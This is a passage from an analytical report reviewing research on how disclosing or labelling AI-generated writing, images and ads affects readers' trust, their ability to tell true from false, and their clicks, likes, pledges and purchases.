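Readers could also start to suspect everyone of using AI, and then not disclosing it would no longer protect writers from distrust. Akpinar and colleagues' machine learning readers already seem somewhat suspicious. When asked to guess who had written an abstract, they chose an answer involving AI 53 times out of 98, though the question itself encouraged suspicion. Members of the public who read the CDC's messages in a 2024 experiment showed no sign of suspicion, but far more people have since used AI to write.

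### Is the loss of trust deserved?

Readers may have good reason to trust an author less when they learn that she used AI, although the word "penalty" suggests that they are being unfair. In Russell and colleagues' audit of American newspapers, articles that a detector classified as AI-generated were far more likely than the others to contain a false claim. Trusting both kinds equally would be a mistake, whatever caused the errors.

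People also seem to make few changes to AI text. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political questions. An AI model then wrote another version based on each writer's views, and the researchers asked the writers to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23% of these paragraphs, mostly in small ways, so a reader who is told "I used AI but I checked it" may reasonably wonder how much checking took place. But a writer may also leave a paragraph alone because she agrees with it. The participants preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better.

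Röttger and colleagues then showed both versions to 10,017 readers who did not know AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated writers 7.8 points more confident and their text 23.4 points more informative in the AI versions. The odds that readers placed a writer in a higher education category were about five times as high for the AI versions. The AI versions also made writers' political opinions seem more extreme, which most writers said they did not want. In a follow-up with 8,798 new readers, people trusted AI-assisted writers more, and found their writing more persuasive, when the AI distorted more.

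So an AI user who keeps quiet may receive trust she has not earned, and part of what she loses by disclosing is that unearned trust. A reader who admired a paragraph's confident tone should reconsider after learning that the tone came from a chatbot. This argument does not apply to everything the AI changes. The AI also made writers much more likely to pass as native English speakers, and a disclosure that undid this would only add to the bias that Hosseini and colleagues worry about.

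Even if AI use deserves a loss of trust, authors who disclose it may lose too much. In the earlier example of 100 reporters, 50 use a chatbot but only five say so. Of the 95 who say nothing, 45 also use one, or about 47%. If using a chatbot justifies a loss of 10 points of trust, a well-informed reader should take about 4.7 points off every silent reporter, so a reporter who discloses should end up only 5.3 points below a silent one. Readers who assume that silent reporters don't use AI will put the gap at 10 points. The five who disclosed have also at least shown that they are honest about something that could hurt them.

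It is less clear whether readers penalise the right people. Sahebi and colleagues' participants sensibly penalised a colleague who had used AI to refine his email much less than one who had not overseen it. Schilke and Reimann's participants also penalised people who had used AI only for proofreading, which seems hard to justify unless they did not believe that the use was so limited. None of these experiments measured whether people who disclose AI use are less careful than those who stay silent. An editor could find out by fact-checking articles from reporters who disclose AI use, reporters who hide it and reporters who use none, although those who hide it would be difficult to recruit.

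## Does a label help readers judge what is true?

Learning that the swimming pool reporter used a chatbot may make readers trust her less without making them better at finding the mistakes in her article. Researchers who test labels have measured three outcomes that people often confuse. *Perceived accuracy* is how true people think an item is. *Persuasion* is how far the item changes their opinion. *Discernment* is how much higher they rate true items than false ones. A label could make readers slightly less sure of the facts in the council story but leave them just as convinced that the pool should have stayed open.

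A label helps readers judge what is true only if it improves discernment, their ability to tell true content from false. In this invented example, readers rate true and false articles from 1 (certainly false) to 5 (certainly true).

| | True articles | False articles | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Label that lowers every rating equally | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Label that makes readers check the facts | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
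| Label that backfires | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.7 |

The equal-drop label lowers belief in true and false articles by the same 0.3 points, so readers are exactly as good at telling them apart as they were without it. A researcher who tested the label only on false articles would conclude that it works, while one who tested it only on true articles would conclude that it does harm.

### Why people mark down labelled news

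*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested true and false headlines together. In the first experiment, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half were true stories from mainstream news outlets, and half were false stories from fact-checking websites. Each story had two headlines, the original and one written by ChatGPT, and the researchers varied which headlines carried the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence".

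The label lowered the perceived accuracy of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, which matches the equal-drop label in the table. It was also small compared with the 1.32-point gap between people's ratings of true and false headlines without labels, with true ones rated higher.

Headlines by human journalists lost about as much when the researchers deliberately mislabelled them as AI-generated, so people were reacting to the label, not to ChatGPT's writing. Without labels, they rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals.

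Participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false". Perceived accuracy fell by 0.58 points when other participants saw false headlines labeled "False". Altay and Gilardi estimate that the AI label's effect, averaged across their measures, was less than a third as large.

Their second experiment, with about 3,000 American and British participants, helps to explain the drop. Some participants read a definition of "AI-generated" before they saw the headlines:

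- a journalist wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style
- a journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft
- AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article

The label had no detectable effect on ratings when it came with either of the milder definitions. With the strongest definition, it lowered ratings about as much as it did with no definition. People who see a label without a definition apparently assume that AI did everything. The experiment can't show whether they object to AI choosing the topic or to AI writing the text, though in a separate question participants associated the label most strongly with AI writing the whole article.

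*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* found a similar drop in a sample that represents the public better. The researchers drew 3,861 British adults at random from a list of addresses, instead of relying on people who sign up for online surveys. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, on a page designed to look like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also made people slightly less interested in the policy, but no more worried about misinformation in general.

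Half of the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in the news. The researchers expected the label to lower accuracy ratings more among these participants, but it lowered them less. Their estimates imply a drop of roughly 0.24 points among people who had read no explanation and only 0.08 among those who had. Both experiments therefore suggest that part of the drop comes from unfamiliarity, either with AI in general or with what the label means.

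### When an equal drop is reasonable

Altay and Gilardi made AI-written and human-written headlines equally likely to be false, so their label carried no information about truth. Anyone who rated a headline lower because of its label was making a mistake. Outside the experiment, labelled articles may be less accurate than unlabelled ones.

In Russell and colleagues' newspaper audit, 41 of the 100 AI articles contained a false claim, compared with five of the 100 human ones. If every AI article had carried a label, and readers had believed each labelled article a little less, they would have been no better at telling the 41 faulty AI articles from the other 59. But they would have been better at telling faulty articles from sound ones across all 200, because AI wrote 41 of the 46 faulty articles.

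But readers would also have believed 59 sound articles less. Whether the label is still worthwhile depends on how many labelled articles are faulty and how much harm the errors do. The European exemption for reviewed text should make the label more worthwhile, because it leaves labels mainly on articles that nobody has checked.

### Persuasion

An article can still persuade people who have doubts about it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 1,601 Americans gave their opinion of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after reading an argument for it. AI wrote every argument, and the researchers corrected the factual errors by hand. Of the participants who saw a label naming an AI or a human as the author, 92.0% believed it.

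The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. This effect differed by 0.11 points between the AI label and no label, with a margin of error of just under two points either way. The label could therefore have removed a small part of the arguments' influence, but not most of it. Arguments with the AI label were about one point less persuasive than those with the label naming a human expert, which could easily be chance. Among older participants, the difference was about three points.

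Perceived accuracy did not fall in this experiment either, although it did in the tests on news. This may be because the label described the author as an "expert AI model" trained in US policy, which is far more flattering than a plain "AI" icon. Also, 31% of the people who saw no label already thought that AI had written the argument, which limits how much difference a label could make.

The British experiment also found no effect on support for the policy. But participants gave their opinion only after reading the article, so the article may not have persuaded anyone in the first place.

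The American arguments were accurate, so it isn't obviously bad that the label didn't reduce their influence. A label that made people ignore sound evidence would be worse than no label. Misleading text is a better test. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with such text, involving 1,223 people in total. A misleading article by an AI influenced participants' reasoning whether they believed its author was a human or an AI, and adding a disclaimer made no difference.

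The researchers also found that warning people in advance lowered their general trust in information from AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's false claims reduced its influence, but only a warning and a correction together eliminated it.

### A label that made false posts more believable

An experiment in China had a more worrying result than an equal drop. In spring 2024, 433 people rated eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, styled after the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote them all from fact-checkers' articles about popular rumours. Four explained the science correctly and four repeated the rumours. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice at the top reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

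The notice made the correct posts less credible and the false ones more credible. On a five-point scale, the published coefficients imply a fall of about 0.2 points for the correct posts and a rise of about 0.7 for the false ones. This notice corresponds to the label that backfires in the table at the start of this section.

The researchers suggest that people think of machines as objective, so an AI label makes a false claim seem more factual, but a correct explanation loses the credit readers would give a human expert. This is a guess, because the experiment did not measure whether participants thought that way.

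A simpler explanation is that the notice made people unsure. Before the experiment, the researchers had selected correct posts that people rated above 3.5 and false posts rated between 1.5 and 2.5. If unsure participants gave answers closer to the middle of the scale, ratings of the correct posts would fall and ratings of the false posts would rise, regardless of what participants believed about AI. Ratings of the false posts also had more room to rise.

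The wording could easily have caused such uncertainty. "Detected" suggests that somebody has examined the post, but doesn't indicate whether they found a problem. A reader might take the notice as a warning, or might assume that the platform checked the post and left it up because it found nothing wrong. A statement from the toolmaker or author that AI wrote the post would not raise this question.

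The study also used only eight posts, with just two false ones per topic. A single rumour that happened to sound more plausible coming from a machine would therefore make up half of the evidence on false posts for its topic. The researchers found no significant differences between individual posts beyond those they had already taken into account, but they acknowledge that they had little chance of finding any with so few posts.

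The result may also depend on the country. The researchers point to evidence that people in China have more favourable attitudes to AI than people in the West. In their experiment, the notice lowered ratings of the correct posts more among participants with more negative attitudes to AI. Altay and Gilardi found no sign that a label made false headlines more believable to American or British readers. The Chinese experiment shows that a label can reduce discernment, but finding out how often this happens would require repeating the experiment with more posts and a plainer notice.

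### The combined evidence on labels

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a Swiss-based research consortium, conducted a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-generated misinformation. The meta-analysis covers 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. Labels modestly reduced credibility on average, but the effects varied so widely that the panel advises against relying on labels alone.

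In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, two scientists from the panel, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), attribute the variation to the labels' design, wording, timing and source. They write that a poor label may do nothing or even backfire, so the Chinese result is unusual but consistent with the rest. They would keep labels and test them more carefully.

The panel found more consistent results for information that people receive before they see misleading content, such as a short explanation of how AI systems work and why they make errors. This information lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. The finding may be compatible with the experiments in which a warning in advance did not reduce the influence of a misleading article, because those experiments measured the article's effect on people's reasoning, not its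 credibility. People may rate an article as less credible and still reason from what they read in it.

Lower belief in misinformation also doesn't show that readers got better at telling true from false. A reminder that AI makes errors could lower belief in accurate AI text too, as labels do. Most of the studies come from the United States and Western Europe, so their average result is a poor guide to how a label would work in China or India, which both now require labels.

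### What people make of content without a label

No platform can label all AI content, so readers also have to judge posts without a label. In a 2020 study of fact-checking warnings, Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried a warning, people became more likely to believe the false headlines without one. They called this the implied truth effect. The equivalent for AI labels is implied authenticity, the tendency to take unlabelled content as human-made or true because other content carries a label.

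In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested for this effect among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw 12 mock Instagram posts. Six had real news photographs, and six had images that AI had made or altered, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

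An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the labelled images by 0.091, or 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels on other posts raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth the size of that drop. In the 2020 research on warnings, the corresponding rise, known as the implied truth effect, was about a third the size of the warnings' own effect.

Implied authenticity does harm if it makes people believe more unlabelled fakes, but it helps if it makes them doubt fewer real photographs. Belief in the real photographs rose by 0.024. Belief in the unlabelled AI images rose by only 0.011, an increase that could be due to chance. The difference between the two increases could also be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence that real photographs benefit more.

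Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the labels improved discernment. Three AI images lost 0.091 each and three gained 0.011 each, an average fall of 0.04. The real photographs gained 0.024, so the gap between real and AI images widened by about 0.06.

The balance would be worse on a platform that labelled fewer AI images. If *c* is the share of them that carry a label, and all the others gain the full 0.019, the average change in belief in AI images is:

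change = −0.091 × c + 0.019 × (1 − c)

This is negative as long as *c* is above about 17%. The five large platforms in Indicator's audit labelled about 30% of AI-generated posts, so belief in AI images would still fall slightly on average. The calculation assumes that implied authenticity is equally strong however many labels people see, which nobody has established. Pawelczyk and colleagues also warn that small increases in belief could matter when millions of people see unlabelled misinformation. An average would not show the damage from one convincing fake that no platform had labelled.

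*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* supports the German finding with two much larger experiments on political news posts, involving 11,044 people. Labelling only some of the content made the rest seem more authentic. The labels also made people doubt the labelled images, as intended, but people believed the posts' claims less even when the claims were true. For example, a reader who learned that a post about a real vote in parliament used a generated picture might doubt that the vote happened.

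Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines, but this is weaker counter-evidence than it seems. An effect as large as the German one would be about 0.1 points on their six-point scale, which is within the margin of error of their second experiment. They also told everyone in that experiment, including the group that saw no labels, that any AI-generated headlines would be labelled. Both groups therefore had the same reason to assume that unlabelled headlines were human-made.

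### When people take real work for AI

*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) found that many people do not accept unlabelled content as real, although implied authenticity might suggest that they usually do. The researchers showed 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California, with either the original news agency photograph or a closely matching image generated by DALL·E. Some participants also saw a line under the picture that credited the agency or identified the image as AI-generated. The researchers later asked participants whether the picture was AI-generated. The table shows how many answered yes.

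| | No line under the picture | Credit or AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 47.2% | 42.9% |
| AI-generated image | 45.8% | 51.6% |

Without a credit or label, people were no more likely to suspect the AI image than the real photograph. Naming the agency reduced mistaken suspicion only slightly. Even when a line under the picture stated that AI had made it, barely half answered correctly.

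The question may have made participants look worse than they were. They had to answer yes or no from memory, they couldn't say they were unsure, and a question about AI can make people suspicious. Still, the result is very different from that of the American persuasion experiment, where 92.0% believed a label that told them who had written the text they were about to read. A small line under a photograph is closer to what newspapers use, and many readers evidently miss or forget it.

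Participants who thought the picture was AI-generated rated the news outlet's quality lower, even when the photograph was real. Some may have suspected the picture because they already distrusted the outlet. To separate the effect of the belief from existing distrust, Adena and colleagues used the AI label, which they had assigned at random and which had led more people to believe that the image was AI-generated. Their estimate suggests that this belief does lower ratings of the outlet. However, the label may also have affected ratings in other ways. For example, one participant took the label under the picture to mean that AI had generated the whole article.

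Readers also accuse books of being AI-generated without a label to prompt them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and classified 38 of the reviews (4.4%) as alleging that AI wrote the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category, including gardening.

At least two accusations were certainly wrong, because the books were published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Some reviewers seem to use "AI-generated" as an insult for dull or repetitive writing. Six complaints were about computer security exam study guides, which are formulaic because they have to follow the exam's published objectives.

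Other reviewers had better evidence, such as one who wrote that the author of a gardening book didn't exist and that the photographs showed the wrong plants. Suspicion was also higher for self-published books, which may well contain more AI text. Nobody established how the accused books had been written, so the share of false accusations is unknown. Readers who can't see what an author has declared to Amazon have to rely on their own impressions, and a human author with a plain style can't easily prove them wrong.

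### Should labels have to reveal what is true?

In these experiments, labels often lowered belief in true and false content alike. They may not make misleading arguments less persuasive, and in one experiment they made false posts more credible. Critics could conclude that labels fail. A defender can reply that many labels are only meant to show where content came from, just as an ingredients list shows what is in food but not whether it has gone off. Some people want to know that a chatbot drafted a news story even if every fact in it is right.

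Altay and Gilardi draw a similar distinction between origin and harm. They recommend labelling false headlines as false, because that reduces belief in them far more than an AI label does. Somebody must first check the claim, though, which takes much longer than reading a mark in a file, and platforms could not do this for every post.

Readers don't keep origin and truth apart, though the defender's reply is right about what a publisher can promise with an origin label. In the German experiment, labeling a post "Misleading" lowered belief in AI images no more than labeling it "AI-generated". Among Americans, however, Wittenberg and colleagues found in their first experiment that "Manipulated" reduced belief in misleading images about twice as much as "AI-generated" did. The neutral label still reduced belief, so a publisher who adds one to be open should expect some readers to take it as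 a warning.

Lawmakers have also encouraged people to expect more of labels, since the European rules are meant to reduce misinformation. It is therefore fair to test whether labels help readers recognise misinformation.

Labels have had mixed results even in informing people about where content came from. Readers of the American policy arguments mostly understood who the author was supposed to be. But readers of the headlines assumed that AI had done more of the work than it may have, and about half of those who saw a labelled news image didn't remember or believe that it was AI-generated. These two failures count against labels even if labels are meant only to show origin, not truth.

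The distinction between origin and truth matters less for some pictures and videos. In March 2026 a former French ambassador to Israel shared a video of missiles falling on Tel Aviv that turned out to be AI-generated. The video was the only evidence that the attack looked like that, so a correct label, if he had noticed it, would have told him what he most needed to know. A chatbot's draft of the council story is different because the minutes of the meeting show how the vote went, whoever wrote the article.

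The photograph of the council meeting falls between these cases. It shows real councillors and two rows of spectators added by AI. A "modified" icon would give readers a reason to doubt the picture without showing which part to doubt, and some might doubt that the meeting took place. If the caption stated that AI had added the spectators in the gallery, readers could disregard them and still believe that the vote happened.

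## Does disclosure change what people click, share or buy?

A reader can doubt a labelled post and still share it, so lower ratings for accuracy or trust do not show what people will do. Some researchers have counted actual clicks, likes or payments. Others have only asked participants what they would do, which is weaker evidence because participants don't have to act on their answers.

### A small average that hides large differences

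*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a meta-analysis in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing*, combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people. It covers consumers' responses to AI in general, including robots and AI in healthcare and investing, as well as AI-made content. Only 67 of the results measure observed behaviour, and the rest measure intentions, feelings and judgments.

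On average, people responded 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI than to humans. If you picked at random one person dealing with a human and one dealing with an AI, the first would respond more favourably about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

That small average poorly predicts the effect for any particular product. The 95% prediction interval, the range that would probably contain the true effect in a new experiment of this kind, runs from −1.20 to 0.78. At the bottom of that range, the penalty for AI is large, and the 56% becomes 80%. At the top, people clearly prefer the AI, and the person dealing with it would respond more favourably about 71% of the time. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third favour AI.

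People reacted worst to robots (−0.83). They minded AI more when it acted with extensive autonomy (−0.28) than when its role was limited (−0.05). The average penalty shrank from 0.42 in results from 2015–2019 to 0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. It was smaller for observed behaviour (0.14) than for other outcomes (0.23), though that difference could be due to chance.

The meta-analysis covers articles from 2002 to 2023, so few of its experiments can have tested labels on content made by modern chatbots or image generators. Newer studies of advertising, social media and online shops are more relevant.

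### Advertisements

Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose compared advertising images made by human experts with images that AI had modified or created. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that the fully AI-generated ads drew up to 19% more clicks than the experts' ads, but that telling consumers about the AI cut clicks by 31.5%. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that the drop occurred in the researchers' field test, so it reflects observed behaviour.

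If both figures apply to the same ads, an AI-generated image that replaces a human-made one with 100 clicks would get 119 clicks without a disclosure and about 82 with one. The advertiser would therefore get the most clicks by using AI and not disclosing it.

New York's law is supposed to prevent this, but its fines may be too low. Suppose the pillow company's video would attract 10,000 clicks without a label, each worth 50 cents. If a label reduces clicks by 31.5%, the company loses $1,575, which is more than the $1,000 penalty for a first violation.

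Patil and Rice (2026) found that click-through rates, the share of people who click on an ad after seeing it, fell by 2.23 percentage points when ads disclosed the use of AI. Their paper in the *Journal of Business Research*, *Is that your best effort?*, reports eight studies that used data from Meta and experiments. According to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, people saw the disclosed ads as low-effort work and assumed that the product was low-quality. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the ad emphasised the efficiency of machines.

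MediaCat does not specify whether the 2.23 points come from real clicks on Meta or from an experiment. The figure is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. An advertiser would lose about a ninth of its clicks if the rate fell from 20% to 17.8%, but more than half if it fell from 4% to 1.8%. Many online ads could not lose 2.23 points because their click-through rates are already lower than that. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an average rate of only 0.71% in its data from Taboola, a network that places ads on news sites.

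Exner and colleagues also observed real clicks, but on ads that did not disclose AI use. Before adjusting for differences between ads, AI images had a click-through rate of 0.76% and human-made images 0.65%. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared ads that the same advertiser had started on the same day in the same campaign. In that comparison, AI images did better than human-made ones only if they did not look AI-generated.

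People therefore respond to AI they suspect as well as AI that somebody discloses. The ads ran in 2023 with images from an early generator, Stable Diffusion 2. Even then, people judged more than 45% of the AI ads to be definitely or probably human-made. As image generators improve, fewer consumers will notice AI without a label, so a label would probably hurt an advertiser more now than in 2023.

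### A test that found no cost

MediaScience, an advertising research company, found no harm from disclosure in a test with 900 Americans. It ran the test with the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute at Adelaide University and with MediaPet, its own AI video platform. Marketing Dive names no outside funder. MediaScience has a commercial interest in the result because it launched MediaPet to produce AI video ads at a fraction of the usual cost (MediaScience, 2025).

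Each participant saw an ad with one of four labels or with none. The table shows the percentage in each group who gave each response.

| Label | Realised AI had generated the ad | Recalled the brand unaided | Had a positive attitude to the brand | Liked the ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 54% | 51% | 63% |
| Icon throughout | 38% | 54% | 44% | 56% |
| Text in the first three seconds | 46% | 60% | 51% | 70% |
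| Text in seconds four to six | 40% | 61% | 49% | 70% |
| Text throughout | 49% | 61% | 49% | 69% |

These results are about memory and attitudes, so they don't contradict the studies of clicks. Someone can remember a brand and like its ad without wanting to visit its website.

The test was also too small to rule out a moderate drop in popularity. With about 180 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about ten percentage points. The ad with an icon was seven points less popular than the unlabelled one, but this may well be chance, because hardly any more people realised that AI had generated it. The seven-point gain for text labels may be chance too.

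About half of the viewers did not realise that AI had generated the ad, even when a text label stayed on screen throughout. Only 13 more viewers in every 100 realised it with the label than without one. An advertiser may therefore avoid a penalty because most viewers miss the label.

### Likes and shares

Carney, Riveros and Tully studied real users' engagement on TikTok after the platform introduced its disclosure policy, and also ran eight experiments. Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement* reports that, among 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, those that disclosed AI received 7–8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement overall, including comments and shares.

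The researchers conclude that people feel less connected to a creator who uses AI, partly because they think the creator put in less effort. Worries about quality and a general dislike of AI did not explain the drop. In the experiments, the penalty disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that sounded demanding to use, such as Photoshop's neural filters.

Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer of Copenhagen Business School found much bigger drops when they asked almost 700 people how they felt about posts and whether they would like or share them. Sørensen reports in *AI labels reduce social media engagement* that emotional engagement was 46 percentage points lower for posts meant to move people, such as a travel influencer's sunset, and 27 points lower for informative posts when the label described them as AI-generated. The drops were about half as large when AI had only enhanced the post.

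One reason for the difference between 7% and 46 points may be that people in an experiment notice the label, though the two figures also measure different things. Wessel says platforms often make their labels easy to overlook, and cites Meta's figure that only about 0.006% of users interacted with its AI labels. If one TikTok viewer in five notices a label, an average fall of 7% in likes would mean a fall of 35% among those who notice it. Clearer labels could then reduce likes far more than the current ones do.

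Not every study finds that disclosure reduces engagement. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports an experiment in which labels helped the 911 participants identify AI content but did not significantly change how likely they were to like, comment on or share it. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, cite a study of short videos in which disclosure made viewers more willing to engage, particularly if they thought the AI was capable. Both studies measured what people said they would do, not their actual behavior.

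### Crowdfunding

Wang and Liang's study has some of the best evidence on how disclosure affects spending. On Kickstarter, people pledge money to projects that do not exist yet, such as board games and films. Kickstarter's *Introducing Our AI Policy* (2023) required creators to disclose AI use from 29 August 2023.

Wang and Liang compared how funding changed for projects involving AI with how it changed for other projects. Suppose that average funding fell from $10,000 before the rule to $5,400 afterwards for AI projects, and from $10,000 to $9,000 for other projects. Without the rule, funding for AI projects would presumably also have fallen to $9,000, so the rule would account for the further drop from $9,000 to $5,400, or 40%.

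Funds fell by an estimated 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%, which implies that the average pledge shrank by about a fifth.

Their method works only if the AI projects before and after the rule were similar, which is doubtful. The researchers identified AI projects by searching for keywords. Before the rule, creators who mentioned AI did so by choice, perhaps because it was a selling point. Afterwards, creators who had used AI just to save money on illustrations had to mention it too. This change in the mix of projects could explain some of the fall.

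Wang and Liang also asked participants in four experiments how willing they would be to pledge. People were less willing when AI had done more of the work, because they thought the creator was less competent. This supports the idea that backers care about AI use, but the experiments compared different disclosures, so they can't show how much a creator would gain by not disclosing AI use.

### Games that declare AI

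Steam shows developers' AI declarations on its store pages, which lets outsiders compare games with and without them. Steam does not publish sales figures, so analysts usually count reviews instead. Game Oracle's *AI in Games* counted each game's reviews in the first month after release.

Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less* describes analyst Ross Burton's study of 9,879 paid Steam games released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9% declared AI use. Games with a declaration averaged four reviews, and the others averaged seven. After Burton accounted for publisher, developer experience and type of game, the gap was about 53%. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, fragwyz compared games released in the same month and also found that those declaring AI did worse. They were about 55% as likely as the others to reach 100 reviews, and this ratio had not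 improved in two years.

A gap like this could arise even if no player cared about AI. Suppose good games average 12 reviews and weak games two, whether or not AI made the artwork. If half of the games without AI are good, they average seven reviews. If only a fifth of the games with AI are good, they average four. These are the averages Burton found, but in this example the declaration had no effect.

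Burton tried to estimate how strong a hidden difference between the games would have to be to explain the 53% gap in reviews. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam can reduce the number of* quotes him as saying it would have to nearly triple the odds of using AI and reduce reviews by 22%. That can't be right for a difference that a game either has or lacks, because even if every AI game had it and no other game did, it would explain a gap of only 22%. It would have to cut reviews by more than half, which a tiny budget could plausibly do. A developer who can't afford an artist is more likely to use AI, and probably can't afford marketing either.

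The choice of comparison group can also create a gap. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) found that games with an AI declaration had review scores 11.9 points lower than a control group's, but rejected AI as the explanation because every game in the control group scored above 80%. The same paper cites an estimate that games with a declaration have grossed $660 million in total, so games can still sell with one.

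Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, found more criticism of AI in the negative reviews of games that declare it than in those of games that don't. But reviewers may have recognised AI in the artwork without reading the declaration. According to *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026), developers complain that the notice alone attracts negative reviews, however little AI they used. To test whether the notice itself affects sales, Steam would have to hide it from a random half of a game's visitors and compare how many people in each half bought the game.

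Similar comparisons are harder for books. When Amazon began asking authors about AI, it did not show their answers to customers, so buyers could not react to them.

### Where a penalty is likely

Sellers probably risk most when customers are paying for a person's skill or attention, most clearly with handmade goods. *More Than Saying "It's AI"* (Le, Khan and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which AI-generated ads made people less willing to buy luxury brands and disclosing AI made people less willing to donate to charity. The experiments measured stated intentions, but the results fit the observed losses on TikTok and Kickstarter.

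Disclosing AI use seems much less risky when the text is factual, as in a washing machine manual, or when AI has only lightly edited it. Le and colleagues also cite a study by Kirk and Givi, in which emotional messages written by AI made customers less loyal and less likely to recommend a company. Kirk and Givi found no such effect when the message was factual or AI had only edited it.

The evidence on how different audiences react is less consistent. Sherlock Communications cites research in which a brand's existing followers reacted less negatively to disclosure than strangers did. On Steam, however, Burton found the largest gaps among established developers, who presumably have the most followers. That could be because an unknown developer's game gets too few reviews to lose many.

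None of the studies of real clicks, likes or payments focused on news. The newspaper would probably lose few clicks by labelling the swimming pool story, because the story is closer to a factual message than to an influencer's sunset post. It would be much riskier to disclose that a chatbot drafted the same reporter's personal column about learning to swim in that pool as a child.

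## How much should a disclosure say?

The newspaper could disclose the chatbot's part in the swimming pool story in five words or five paragraphs. Most experiments on disclosure have tested notices of only a few words. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues compared a short notice with a long one. Most readers wanted the long notice, but they trusted some articles less when they saw it.

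### One line or a paragraph

Participants read 12 short articles, half about politics and half about lifestyle topics, in three sessions of four. ChatGPT produced every article from a real news story, either making very small changes or writing most of the text. The first session had no notices. In the other two, one group saw a one-line notice above each article and another saw a detailed one. Each group had one session of lightly changed articles and one of mostly generated articles.

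For a mostly generated article, the one-line notice read "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The detailed notice listed what the tool had done, such as developing the story and drafting the text. It also mentioned the outlet's principles, gave an address for reporting errors and stated that human editors had reviewed the final version.

Participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate each article was, which gave a trust score from 3 to 15. They could also spend a token to see which news story an article came from. After each session they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet behind the articles.

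| | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Articles whose source participants checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Participants who would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed notice lowered trust in the lifestyle articles but not in the political ones. Subscriptions fell significantly only when the notice was detailed and AI had written most of the text. In that case, four of 18 people would have subscribed.

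Afterwards, interviewers showed everyone both kinds of notice. Of the 34 people in the analysis, 22 preferred the detailed notice and 11 preferred the one-line notice. Those who preferred the detailed notice liked that it gave a contact for errors and said a human had approved the article. The one-line notice for lightly changed articles mentioned an "extra layer" in the editing process, and one participant doubted that their mother would understand it.

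The experiment is too small to support general conclusions. Prajod and colleagues recruited 40 people around an academic institute and excluded six who missed or did not read a notice. That left 16 in the one-line group, too few to rule out a moderate loss of trust. All participants had used AI tools before, and nobody had to pay for a subscription.

The increase in source-checking may also be due to the order of the articles rather than the notices. Everyone read the articles without notices first and believed that tokens were limited, so they had a reason to save them for later. Eight people said they used a token because they had reached the last article. When asked why they checked sources, more participants mentioned interest in the topic than trust.

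It is also unclear what about the detailed notice put readers off. It was longer and disclosed more AI use. For lightly changed articles, the one-line notice mentioned only editing, while the detailed notice mentioned structuring the content, refining the language and suggesting fact-checks. The detailed notice also praised the outlet's "commitment to transparency and responsible innovation in journalism", which may also have put some readers off. A plain, specific notice of the same length might have done better.

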